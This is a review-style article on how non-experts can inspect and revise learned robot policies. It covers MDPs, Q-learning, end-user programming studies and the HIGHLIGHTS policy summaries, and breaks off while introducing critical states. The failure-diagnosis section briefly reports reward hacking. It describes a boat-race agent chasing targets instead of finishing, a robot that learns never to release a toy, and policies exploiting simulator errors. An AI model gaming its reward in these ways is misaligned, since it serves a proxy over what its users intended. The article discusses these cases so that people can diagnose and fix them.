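# Showing non-experts what a learned robot policy will do, so that they can inspect and revise it

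## From a stated task to a learned policy, and why people need to see it

A robot policy is a rule that determines which action a robot takes in each situation. Programmers can write this rule by hand, but in robot learning a computer program derives it from a numerical statement of what the user wants or from examples of people doing the task. The result is often a rule that few people can read. The owner of such a robot can watch what it has done, but it is much harder to predict what the robot will do in a room it has not yet entered.

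Researchers in human-robot interaction and explainable machine learning have therefore looked for ways to show policies to non-experts, meaning people without training in machine learning or robotics. They play simulated runs, draw graphics over the real workspace, run the policy on the robot itself or describe it in words. These methods are meant to help people revise a policy as well as understand it. Someone who sees that the robot is going to do the wrong thing should be able to change the goals, rewards or examples behind the policy and get a better one. To do so, they need some idea of how a stated task turns into behaviour.

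### Finding a toy in four rooms

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people to program a simulated robot in a home with a kitchen, bedroom, playroom and porch. In one of the ten tasks, the robot has to find a toy that isn't always in the same room and bring it to the playroom.

The standard way to state such a problem is as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of *states*, each a full description of the situation. Here, a state specifies which room the robot is in and where the toy is, either in one of the four rooms or in the robot's gripper, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 states. The *actions* are going to any of the four rooms, picking up the toy and putting it down. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. In a simple simulation, picking up the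 toy always works when the robot is in the same room, but on a real robot it might fail one time in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

The *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome. Ayalew and colleagues let users mark a goal as low, medium or high priority, which they translated into rewards of 1, 3 and 5, so a high-priority goal of having the toy in the playroom is worth 5. For simplicity, the example assumes the run ends on delivery. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.92, the value in the study, a reward of 5 that arrives on the third action is worth 5 × 0.92² ≈ 4.23.

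A *policy*, written π, assigns an action to each state, and a *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting state. With the robot in the bedroom and the toy in the kitchen, a good rollout has four actions: go to the kitchen, pick up, go to the playroom, put down. The learner's objective is the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t}\right]$$

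where $r_t$ is the reward from the action at step *t* and the expectation averages over everything left to chance, such as where the toy starts and whether a grasp succeeds.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. If a robot is beside the toy in the kitchen and acts well after its next action, picking up the toy has a Q-value of 4.23. Going to the porch first has a Q-value of 3.58 because the detour adds two moves.

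The robot in the study has to find a toy, but it senses only the room it is in and remembers nothing about the rooms it has left, so it never has the full state. Problems of this kind are called *partially observable*, and the policy must act on sensor readings instead. A fixed tour is good enough for one toy in four rooms. The robot moves from each empty room to the next, repeating the circuit until it sees the toy.

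### How a program arrives at the policy

If the program has the transition probabilities, it can compute the answer by *value iteration*. It keeps one number for each state, the best total reward obtainable from there, starts them all at zero and sweeps through the states again and again, applying

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

In the version of the task where the robot knows where the toy is, the first sweep gives a value of 5 to the state in which the robot stands in the playroom holding the toy, since putting it down earns the reward. The second sweep gives 4.6 to holding the toy anywhere else, the third gives 4.23 to standing beside the toy in another room, and the fourth gives 3.89 to the remaining states. A fifth sweep changes nothing. In each state, the policy then takes the action that produced the maximum value. The computation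 is fast for a home this small. With all states and actions included, Ayalew and colleagues' programs needed a median of 0.047 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

Often nobody has the transition probabilities, and the robot has to learn by trial and error. *Q-learning*, the textbook method, keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

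$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.5 and a table full of zeros, the first successful delivery raises the entry for putting the toy down in the playroom to 2.5. The next time the robot carries the toy into the playroom, the entry for that move rises to 1.15. Value seeps backwards in this way, run after run, towards the states where the search begins. The robot must also keep trying actions that do not look best at the moment, or it will never discover that one of them is better.

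In learning from demonstration, a person steers the robot through the task several times instead of assigning rewards, and the program records which action followed which situation. The simplest version, imitation, fits a function that reproduces the person's actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the examples, then learns from that reward as before. The inferred reward is a guess, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a useless one that gives everything the same reward. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the most compelling results in robotics so far have come from large-scale imitation, in which neural networks map camera images and other sensor readings to motor targets for jobs such as folding clothes or making coffee.

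### Why the result is hard to inspect

With 20 states, a person could print the policy as a table and read it. With ten movable objects in the same four rooms instead of one, and a gripper that can hold only one at a time, the number of states grows to about 14.7 million. A robot that works from camera images has no list of states to print. Its policy is normally a neural network, whose many numerical parameters act together on every decision, and no single parameter corresponds to a condition such as "when the toy is on the porch".

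Some researchers try to make learned policies readable. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and separates policies that are readable by design, such as a set of rules or an equation, from explanations added after learning. Of the works he lists that produce a readable policy, 54 learn it directly and 34 fit a readable copy to an opaque original. A copy is informative only to the extent that it matches the original, and it can also be too long to use. Ringer and Tokic (2026) point out that decision trees extracted from trained networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and they set out to prune these trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*.

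Even short, readable rules can be hard to check, because the robot's behaviour depends on how they combine. Suppose a search policy has two rules: "If you are in the kitchen and see no toy, go to the bedroom" and "If you are in the bedroom and see no toy, go to the kitchen". Each rule looks sensible, but if the toy is on the porch, together they send the robot back and forth forever. Someone watching a rollout would notice the problem in a few seconds.

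Reading the specification, meaning everything the user supplied to define the task, does not help much either. A reward of 5 for a toy in the playroom defines success, but it does not determine which rooms the robot searches first or whether it goes through the bedroom while someone is asleep there.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a viewer watches the robot enter the kitchen, where the toy is, but the toy never reaches the playroom. Three different faults could cause this, and fixing one would not fix the others.

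The user may have stated the task wrongly. Ayalew and colleagues recruited 409 people online, only 7.6% of whom reported any experience of reinforcement learning, and classified the mistakes in the programs that failed. With an interface that asked only for goals, 34% of the people whose programs failed had listed a goal for every step instead of the final outcome. Such extra goals can change what the robot learns to do. Suppose the user of the toy-fetching robot adds a low-priority goal, "holding the toy", which gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the robot has the toy in its gripper. Picking the toy up and taking it straight to the playroom now gives a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.92 + 5 × 0.92² = 6.15. Holding it forever gives 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + … = 12.5. A perfect learner therefore picks up the toy and never lets go. More training would only make this behaviour more reliable;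 the solution is to delete the extra goal.

Experts run into the same problem, which the field calls reward hacking. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes an agent in a boat race that pursued the special targets along the track because they gave more reward than finishing. Leaving something out is as damaging as putting too much in. When Ayalew and colleagues asked people to list states and actions as well as goals, 49% of those who failed had omitted some that the task required. If "pick up" is missing from the list, the robot cannot learn to move the toy until the user adds that action.

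The task may also be stated correctly but learned incompletely. Perhaps training stopped early and the toy had hardly ever been in the kitchen, so the Q-values for that situation are still close to zero and the robot's choice there is little better than random. The user should then keep the reward as it is and ask for more training runs that begin with the toy in the kitchen. Policies learned from demonstrations can have a similar problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes vision-language-action policies, which act on camera images and a written instruction, as highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and to the wording of the instruction. A robot that saw only a red bear in daylight may fail with a grey rabbit in the evening. The obvious remedy is more varied demonstrations, although it is harder here to tell a bad statement of the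 task from incomplete learning, because the demonstrations are both the statement and the training data.

The last possibility is that the policy is fine in the simulator and the simulator differs from the house. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, catalogue the differences together with the behaviour each one tends to produce. Simplified models of contact lead to grasps that slip. Wrong values for mass or friction make a robot overshoot or stop short, and a battery that sags under load leaves the motors weaker than the policy requires. Learning makes matters worse, because a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. In the kitchen, then, the robot may close its gripper on a soft toy that the simulator treated as a rigid block, and drop it, and try again. The cure is a better model of the toy, or training across many randomly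 varied simulations so that the policy tolerates the difference, and this is usually a job for an engineer. The simulator need not be perfect. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, the difference between the two environments, from the *performance gap*,

$$G_{\text{perf}}=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

where *J* is the expected discounted reward of the policy in each environment. A robust policy can have a small performance gap in spite of a large reality gap.

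A viewer can rarely identify the fault from one failed run, but comparing runs can reveal it. The viewer can compare the total discounted reward, under the stated reward function, of the run the user wanted and the run the robot produced. If the unwanted run scores higher, the user stated the task wrongly, and if the wanted run scores higher, the learning fell short. If the policy delivers the toy in simulation but drops it in the house, the simulator is probably at fault, and someone who had seen only simulated clips would have had no warning.

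Few non-experts will do this arithmetic unaided. They form impressions instead. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) groups the inferences that people draw from watching a learning agent under four themes: its goals, its knowledge, its decision making and how it learns. Viewers therefore form views about whether a machine is pursuing the wrong goal or has not learned enough, which is roughly the distinction they need to choose between changing the reward and training for longer. These themes do not show how often viewers are right.

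### The loop, and two ways to intervene

The work runs in a loop: the user specifies the task, a program learns a policy, an interface shows some of what the policy does, and the user judges it. If the policy is wrong, the user revises the specification and the program learns again. Experts already work like this. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe reward design as alternating between evaluating a reward function and improving it until the designers find it acceptable. Zhao, Littman and colleagues, in *Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a tool to guide non-experts through the same loop.

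Users need to see what a policy will do before they can revise it. Nobody can watch rollouts from 14.7 million states, so a person or a program has to choose which clips to show. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024) offers some evidence that showing users what a robot will do helps. It presents Polaris, a system in which users state goals and a planner fills in the actions, and reports that feedback about the plan improved the programs people wrote. This result applies only in part to learned policies, because Polaris uses a planner, and a plan for one situation is far easier to display than a policy for all of them.

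A user who dislikes what the interface shows can make a *revision*, which changes the specification and lets the program relearn the policy, or a *policy edit*, which changes the policy directly. Suppose the robot goes to search the bedroom when it finds the kitchen empty, and the user wants it to stay out of the bedroom. To make a revision, the user adds a penalty for entering the bedroom. After relearning, the robot may act differently in any state from which it used to head for the bedroom, including states the user never looked at. This broad effect is useful, but if the penalty is too large, the robot will abandon a toy that is in the bedroom. To make a policy edit, the user changes the policy's row for an empty kitchen so that the robot goes to the porch. The edit takes effect immediately and is easy to check, but if the row for the playroom also points to the bedroom, the robot will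 still go in from there.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi see an advantage in direct advice about actions when a task has many conflicting objectives, because the user can correct the behaviour without expressing every trade-off as a reward. However, the user must already know a nearly optimal way of doing the task. The system must also store the user's edits separately, or the next round of learning from the unchanged specification will bring back the old behaviour.

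## Interfaces where users state the problem and watch the learned policy

Many tools let ordinary users praise or correct a robot as it learns, but only after an expert has defined the states, actions and rewards. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues designed a graphical tool that lets users define the learning problem themselves.

### A proposal for people who have never heard of an MDP

Users of the proposed tool would build a Markov decision process (MDP) from menus. For a robot that works among people, the menus offer state features such as a person's distance and mood, actions such as looking at someone or speaking a phrase, and outcomes to reward, such as a person following the robot's directions. Choosing states and actions is hard because too many make training very long, while too few may leave out something important and cause the robot to learn a poor policy.

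Users who found this way of thinking unnatural could instead write predictions as IF-THEN statements. The tool would infer from "IF a person starts hitting the robot THEN the robot should run away" that the problem needs a state feature for being hit and an action for running away. It would use the statement only to suggest what belongs in the problem, so the robot may still learn a different response if that earns more reward. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how the tool would derive rewards from such statements.

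The tool would then suggest changes to the draft, such as dropping a redundant feature or adding a relevant one, and the user would accept or reject each. During training, the interface would show the policy at every time step, so the user could see how quickly the robot learned the right behaviour. After training, it would show the final policy, and the user could also watch the robot carry it out in simulation or in the real world.

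The paper's example is a shop robot that must keep customers as satisfied as possible. Each customer counts as one run, and the customer's rating in an exit survey is the reward. The user picks customers' mood as a state feature and greeting or approaching them as actions. The tool suggests adding customers' ages as a feature, since children might be more likely to get in the robot's way, and running away as an action. The user accepts both. After training, the user sees that the robot walks away from people who deliberately block its path, and wonders whether it would do better to ask them politely to move. The robot could not have learned to ask because asking was not in its list of actions, so the user adds it and trains again.

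In this story, the display shows a gap that the user overlooked when writing the specification. It also shows the effect of the tool's own suggestion, since the robot could leave only because the user had accepted it.

Zhao and colleagues published only sketches of this tool and a plan to try out prototypes with users, build the tool, and then run a study in which people would train a robot. They considered including a comparison group whose version would have neither suggestions nor policy displays. This would have helped to measure the combined value of the two features, but not the separate effect of each.

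### Four ways to program the same robot

Three years later, Ayalew and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, tested a simpler version of the idea. They built their interface on Blockly, Google's toolkit for languages in which people program by snapping blocks together. The left half of the screen showed the simulated home from the toy-fetching example. On the right, users assembled blocks such as "I am in the kitchen" or "pick up the toy", then pressed "Run Program" to watch the robot.

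The team designed two ways to state a learning problem. In *Full-MDP*, the user lists the states the robot should consider, the actions it may try and the goals it should reach. In *Goal-MDP*, the user lists only the goals, and the software includes every available state and action. Goal-MDP saves the user work but needs more computation. Its median time to compute a policy was about six times that of Full-MDP, though in a home this small it was still less than a twentieth of a second. In both versions, value iteration turns the prioritised goals into a policy, using the rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and the discount factor of 0.92 from the toy-fetching example. The interface then plays simulated runs from random starting conditions.

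Goals have to describe something the robot can sense from the room it is in. To get a toy into the playroom, the user therefore joins two blocks with "and": "I am in the playroom" and "a toy is in the room". This is easy enough when the robot finishes in the right place anyway. To get all toys *out* of the kitchen, however, the user has to make the goal being in the kitchen and seeing no toy there. A correct run then ends with the robot going back to the kitchen after removing the last toy, which a viewer could easily take for a fault.

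Ayalew and colleagues compared these interfaces with two established ones. In *sequential programming*, the user writes out the steps, including any loops and conditions. In *trigger-action programming*, the user writes rules such as "if I arrive in the kitchen and there is a toy in the room, then pick up the toy". These rules resemble the IF-THEN statements in the 2022 proposal, but here they are the program itself, which the robot follows.

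The researchers recruited adults in the United States through the online study platform Prolific and did not screen out programmers. Of the 409 people in the analysis, 34% had taken at least a course or tutorial in programming. Each person completed a written tutorial with a quiz and a guided practice session, then used one interface for three of ten household tasks. The *Supplementary Material* reproduces the instructions. The easiest task was to move from the bedroom to the kitchen, and another was to fetch coffee from the bedroom. In two tasks, the robot had to keep away from a person who wandered around the house, and in one of these it otherwise had to stay in the kitchen. In two others, it had to clear three pieces of mail or an unknown number of toys from a room. In the remaining four, the user did not know in advance where the toy or the person would be, or whether the robot would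 find mail or coffee.

For tasks with random elements, the researchers ran each submitted program five times from random starts and counted it as correct only if every run succeeded. This test is fairly strict, but it can miss faulty programs. A program that fails from one of four equally likely starting conditions would still pass all five runs about 24% of the time.

Usability is a score out of 100 on a standard ten-item questionnaire, and confidence is how strongly users agree, from 1 to 5, that they have programmed the robot correctly.

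| Interface | Correct programs | Blocks used | Minutes taken | Usability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72.35% | 6.17 | 4.75 | 67.89 | 4.12 |
| Trigger-action | 67.89% | 10.24 | 4.33 | 68.94 | 4.31 |
| Goal-MDP | 59.93% | 2.84 | 5.28 | 61.56 | 4.05 |
| Full-MDP | 50.68% | 8.65 | 5.34 | 54.47 | 3.63 |

Full-MDP did significantly worse than every other interface and was clearly too hard. The Goal-MDP row is more open to interpretation.

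### Is stating goals as good as writing steps?

Ayalew and colleagues conclude that Goal-MDP is a viable alternative to the established methods and that people performed about as well with it, but their correctness results are less favorable. People produced correct programs significantly more often with sequential programming than with Goal-MDP, by 12 percentage points (p = 0.010). In a statistical model that adjusted for the task and for people's age, gender and programming experience, the odds of a correct program with Goal-MDP were about half those with sequential programming. The eight-point gap between Goal-MDP and trigger-action programming was not significant.

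They support the claim by pointing out that Goal-MDP matched the established methods on eight of the ten tasks. But the 409 participants each attempted only three tasks, spread across four interfaces, so about 31 people attempted any given task with any given interface. A 12-point gap between two groups of that size is roughly one standard error, so a test on a single task would usually miss a difference as large as the one in the pooled data. The lack of a significant difference on eight tasks is therefore weak evidence that the interfaces are equally good.

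The case for Goal-MDP is more plausible for tasks with many possibilities. Stating a goal leaves the search to the learner, so the user doesn't have to write steps telling the robot to check the kitchen, then the porch, then the playroom. Ayalew and colleagues report that Goal-MDP users did better than trigger-action users when the toy could be in any room, and that their performance dropped less than other users' when a task involved uncertainty.

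Goal-MDP users' apparent robustness to uncertainty may partly reflect trouble with an easy task. The researchers measured each difficulty by comparing a task that had it with one that did not, and three of these pairs shared the same easier task, moving either mail or coffee from the porch to the kitchen. Goal-MDP users did unusually badly on it, so their performance had less room to drop on the harder tasks. One of the faulty programs in the *Supplementary Material* shows a possible cause, which is that the user had misunderstood the "and" block. A goal that asks for coffee *and* mail can never come true because only one of the two is present in any run.

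The advantage in the toy search is also uncertain. The article reports it as significant, but the supplementary material lists no significant difference between any two interfaces on that task. The article also gives the same test statistic, 7.44, for the hard task, where Goal-MDP beat trigger-action programming, and the easy one, where it lost, so one of these figures may be an error.

Goal-MDP programs were clearly shorter than sequential ones, with fewer than half as many blocks, but they were no quicker to write. Dividing the average times by the average lengths gives nearly two minutes per block for Goal-MDP and about 46 seconds for sequential programming. People apparently spent the extra time per block working out what to say. The usability scores are largely inconclusive, because the Goal-MDP score did not differ significantly from any of the others, including the poor score for Full-MDP.

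### What went wrong in the programs

According to the full table in the *Supplementary Material*, 46% of the people whose Goal-MDP programs failed had overlooked a situation that the task could produce, for example by providing for coffee but forgetting mail. This fault was more common than listing a goal for every step, the mistake behind the robot that never lets go of its toy. The share was similar for sequential programming (48%) and trigger-action programming (45%). It seems that people who stated goals still had to imagine the situations the robot might face.

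Other mistakes were particular to stating goals. Of the Goal-MDP failures, 30% involved goals with no clear order of priority, 20% a misunderstanding of what the robot can sense, and 12% misuse of "and". Some programs had several faults, so the figures for all faults add up to more than 100%. These percentages are based on only 50 incorrect programs, whereas three tasks per person and a 60% success rate would imply more than 120. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, so the percentages are best read as a rough ranking.

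The main problem with Full-MDP is missing states and actions. The suggestions in the 2022 proposal would have addressed this, but the 2025 interface did not have those suggestions. Goal-MDP avoids the problem by including every state and action, which works for four rooms but would not work for a shop full of customers whose ages and moods might matter.

Listing steps need not be an error. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, users of the Polaris system draw a chain of checkpoints, each with its own goals. A carer might want a resident alerted before lunch is delivered, and the planner keeps that order. In Goal-MDP, by contrast, all goals are active from the start. Since many people think of a task as a series of stages, an interface that lets them write it that way might prevent a good share of these failures, provided the learner follows the stages in order.

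### How a low-priority goal can win

A learner that maximises discounted reward does not always choose the higher-priority goal, though most people would expect it to after reading the interface's tutorial. In the tutorial, users read about a robot with a high-priority goal of keeping its battery charged and a medium-priority goal of cleaning the room. They learn that the robot will choose the battery if it cannot do both at once.

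The following case is arithmetic with the study's numbers and does not come from the study. Suppose someone wants a cup of coffee taken to a garden office, 25 steps away, and makes this a high-priority goal. In case the office is locked, they add a low-priority fallback, coffee on the kitchen counter, which is one step away. There is only one cup, and the run ends when the robot puts it down, so the robot can reach only one of the goals. With the office unlocked and the way clear, the two options are worth

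$$5\times 0.92^{25}\approx 0.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times 0.92^{1}=0.92$$

The robot puts the coffee on the counter, although the user gave the office five times the reward.

The distance at which this happens depends on the two priorities. A high-priority goal loses to a low-priority one when it takes at least 20 more steps, and to a medium-priority one when it takes at least seven more. A 20-step difference would be unusual in the study's home, where every room is one action from every other, but a seven-step difference would not. Each additional toy that the robot has to clear from a room adds about four actions (go back, pick up, leave and put down), so two more toys are enough to make a high-priority goal lose to a medium-priority one.

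Someone watching the simulation would see the robot turn to the counter, put the cup down and stop. The policy is already optimal for the reward it was given, so more training would make no difference, but the user could easily and wrongly conclude that the robot does not know the way to the office or needs more training. The office already has the highest priority, so the user cannot raise it. They might instead add a goal for each stage of the journey, which is the mistake that caused a third of the failed Goal-MDP programs to fail.

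Deleting the fallback or changing the discount factor helps. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.92, the office is worth 3.89 and the counter 0.99, so the robot takes the coffee to the office. But users could not change the discount factor, and the tutorial only hinted at it by saying that the robot tries to achieve its goals "as quickly and as often as possible". Watching the run alone does not reveal the cause. A viewer who also saw 0.62 next to the office and 0.92 next to the counter would at least know that the robot had compared the two and assigned the office a lower value.

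### What people got from watching

Ayalew and colleagues showed comparable simulations to users of all four interfaces, so that the displays would not distort the comparison between programming methods. Because nobody in the study programmed without seeing the result, it cannot show how much the simulated runs helped. The best evidence on that is still the result for Polaris, which displays a planner's output and not a learned policy.

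It is unclear how much participants watched, because the software recorded the number of test runs but neither the article nor the *Supplementary Material* reports it. After each task, the researchers also asked participants whether they had made a program and later realised it was wrong, and how they had corrected it, but they do not report how many had. These figures would be useful because the most common error was one that random starts can expose. If mail and coffee are equally likely, a user who has forgotten the mail will see the robot fail in at least one of three runs seven times out of eight. People still submitted such programs. They may have stopped after one good run, or they may have seen the failure and been unable to fix it. A better choice of clips would help only in the first case.

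Goal-MDP users rated their confidence at an average of 4.05 out of 5, although about 40% of their programs were wrong. This average doesn't prove that the users with faulty programs were confident, because if all the successful users had answered 5, the others would have needed to average only 2.6. Comparing the interfaces gives stronger evidence. Sequential programmers were right 12 percentage points more often than Goal-MDP users, but their confidence was only 0.07 points higher. At least at the level of groups, confidence was a poor guide to correctness, even though everyone could run the program and watch.

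Ayalew and colleagues name the lack of a debugging tool as a hurdle for both learning-based interfaces. Mistakes often made the robot stand still or behave in confusing ways, and the simulation didn't show why. People who learned sequential or trigger-action programming read in their tutorials that if the robot remained inactive, they should check the program, stop it, make changes and run it again. The tutorials for the two learning-based interfaces left this advice out, which made the problem slightly worse.

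As a remedy, the researchers suggest letting users add positive and negative rewards and immediately watch the robot's plan change. This would usually be fast enough in a home like theirs, where three quarters of the Goal-MDP policies took less than 0.65 seconds to compute. In the coffee example, a user could gradually lower the reward for the counter and see the robot set off for the office once that reward fell below about 0.68. Watching this change would teach the user more about discounting than a paragraph in a tutorial. The idea is untested, and it would be much harder to use with policies that take an hour to learn.

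### Longer training and more to look at

*MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for policies of that slower kind. The learner controls a simulated human arm with 26 muscles instead of a robot. Designers of touchscreens and augmented-reality menus can use the tool to estimate how easily people would reach their buttons. The user places targets and buttons with sliders, checks a preview of the scene and adjusts the weights of four parts of the reward: closeness to the target, a bonus for each target reached, a bonus for finishing the whole sequence and a penalty for muscular effort. The reward equation on the screen updates when the user changes a weight.

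The tool plots each part of the reward separately during training, along with the success rate for each target, then provides videos of the finished policy. The plots give designers some of the information that users of the household interface lacked. An arm that hangs motionless in a video might be badly trained, or it might have learned that the penalty for moving exceeds the reward. If the plot shows that the effort penalty outweighs the other parts of the reward, the designer knows to reduce its weight. A success rate that stays at zero for the fourth target suggests that the target is out of reach.

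Bhattarai and colleagues tried the tool in a two-hour workshop with 12 human-computer interaction researchers, not members of the general public. Eight called themselves novices in reinforcement learning, and all had a 20-minute introduction to it. Each participant then had 15 minutes to set up a task and start training. Training took 20 to 60 minutes, and participants had about five minutes to evaluate the result. All 12 obtained a policy. On average, they rated the ease of judging its quality at 3.75 out of 5. Several said the videos gave them an intuitive sense of how well the policy worked, but some found the plots overwhelming. One would have preferred far fewer metrics and a better description of what each meant.

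The workshop did not test whether participants judged their policies correctly, and it had no comparison group. One comment suggests that videos can mislead. A participant was impressed that the simulated user seemed to understand physical constraints, since the torso sometimes blocked its movements. But a physics engine stops an arm at the torso whatever the policy does, so the collision is not evidence of what the policy has learned. If anything, it shows the policy sending the arm where it cannot pass.

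Workshop participants also had no time to test their revisions. They suggested changing the reward weights to reduce jitter or produce more natural movement, but could not retrain the policy to see whether the changes worked. On a standard pointing task, the tool's default settings cut training from 6.9 hours to 36 minutes on the same hardware. Even so, a user of the household interface could have tried hundreds of goals in the time it took a workshop participant to see the result of one set of weights. Users need to learn more from each run when training is slower.

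Huber's master's thesis at Mississippi State University, *Toward approachable reinforcement learning* (2025), also starts from visual programming. People without specialist training can use such systems to have a program learn the best policy for their own problem, but they cannot read the resulting policy. Huber asked large reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before they answer, to turn the policy into rules that a person could follow. The models did better with records of the learner's runs when chance played little part in the environment, and better with the policy itself when chance played a large part. A plausible explanation is that a few runs cover most of what can happen in a predictable environment but very little in an unpredictable one, and the same ought to hold for a human viewer. But the thesis compares models and prompts, and its abstract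 reports no test of whether people understood the rules.

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) reports a more thorough test with ordinary users. It refers to earlier graphical interfaces for stating goals, but its users teach by instruction and demonstration. In the study, 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, taught a simulated car to drive round a track. They demonstrated by driving it with a gamepad, and decided when it drove well enough to stop teaching. As in the household study, they could watch the learned policy at any point and try again. One group could also give instructions in plain English, such as to slow down before turns. A language model turned these instructions into the structure of the policy, and people could read a summary of the resulting strategy.

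The group with instructions produced more robust policies than a group that gave only demonstrations, and found the system no harder to use. It also had a different kind of policy and an extra display, so it is unclear how much the summary contributed. The summary describes which features the policy uses and how they are connected, but omits most of the numerical weights that training assigns to them. It can therefore be correct that the car's speed depends on the coming bend while the learned weights make the car brake far too late, an error that users would see only in a run.

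Zhu and colleagues also let people choose the starting conditions of each run, including the car's position, direction and speed. After trying to correct the car's behaviour in a sharp bend, a user can return directly to that bend, whereas a user of the household simulation must wait for the same situation to recur by chance. But people will try only the situations they think of, and overlooked situations were the most common cause of failure in Goal-MDP programs.

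## Choosing which behaviour to show

A program can search more widely than a user who sets up each test run by hand, because it can run the policy thousands of times and select the few moments worth showing. Researchers call this selection a *policy summary*. Saulières lists summaries as one of four ways to explain a whole policy, along with readable policies, readable versions of the MDP and tools for visual analysis.

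The simplest method is to have the viewer watch the robot from the start until they run out of time. Picking clips at random is hardly more work. Both methods show mostly routine behaviour. If a robot spends most of its day crossing empty rooms, the viewer will mostly see it crossing empty rooms.

### Moments when a mistake would be costly

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing the states in which the choice of action makes the most difference. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

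$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose a household robot is carrying a cup and has four actions available. The Q-values below are made up.

| State | Q-values of the four actions | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| In an empty kitchen, with several ways to go | 3.6, 3.5, 3.4, 3.3 | 0.3 |
| At the top of the stairs | turn away 4.2, wait 3.8, back up 3.6, drive forward −10 | 14.2 |

The viewer should see which action the robot takes at the top of the stairs, because one of the actions there would be disastrous. A clip of the robot in the kitchen would teach the viewer very little, since any action is acceptable there.

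To make a summary, the program needs the policy, its Q-values, a simulator and a limit on the number of clips. In their experiments, Amir and Amir allowed five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. The program works as follows:

1. Run the policy and compute the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Start a clip around the current state if the summary still has room, or if this state is more important than the least important one in the summary. In the second case, drop the old clip.
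3. Let the clip run for 10 more states and include about 30 earlier ones, so that the viewer sees how the situation arose.
4. Choose no new clip for 50 states, to prevent overlaps, then continue until the simulations end.

The output is five short videos. Because of the pause in step 4, the program can miss a more dangerous moment that comes 20 steps after one it has just chosen, although a similar moment may turn up in another game.

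A more common problem is that the most important states resemble each other. If the stairs have the largest gap in the house, all five clips may show the stairs. Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. Say a full summary contains clips of the stairs (importance 14), a hot stove (9) and a narrow door (3), and the robot then reaches another state on the stairs, with importance 15. The basic program drops the door clip and shows the stairs twice. The variant replaces the old stairs clip instead, so the door stays in the summary. The variant needs a way to measure how similar two states are, which is easy when states are lists of numbers but harder when they are camera images.

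### Can people pick the better player?

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a special pellet, the player can also eat ghosts, for 200 points each. They trained three automatic players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. After training, the players scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively.

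The 40 participants in the first experiment came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had to pass a quiz on the rules. They saw summaries of two players side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. They compared all three pairs of players with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and the first clips of the game.

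The odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. A 2.4-fold increase in the odds would raise a 70% chance of choosing correctly to about 85%. The advantage over random clips was significant only when participants compared the 400-game player with the 2,000-game player. The two weaker players were hard to tell apart with any summary, and the weakest and strongest were so different that random clips were enough. The opening clips misled participants about that last pair. Participants often described the strongest player as reckless, so Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game.

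A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Basic HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, now for every pair. On the hardest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than basic HIGHLIGHTS, with about four times the odds of a correct choice. Participants often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker player. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since people did worse with basic HIGHLIGHTS on that pair than they had in the first experiment. However, the difference remained significant when the researchers pooled the data from both experiments.

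Participants could not always tell when a summary had helped them. In the first experiment, they were more accurate at choosing between the 400-game and 2,000-game players with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it omits.

Choosing the better of two policies is also easier than finding out what is wrong with one. Amir and Amir point out that clips of states where the two policies act differently might work better for making that choice. Clips of unusual moments can mislead someone who wants to know how often a policy fails.

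### Critical states and when to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, were interested in a different decision. A passenger in a self-driving car has to decide whether to ride in it at all and, during the ride, when to grab the wheel. They call a state *critical* if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

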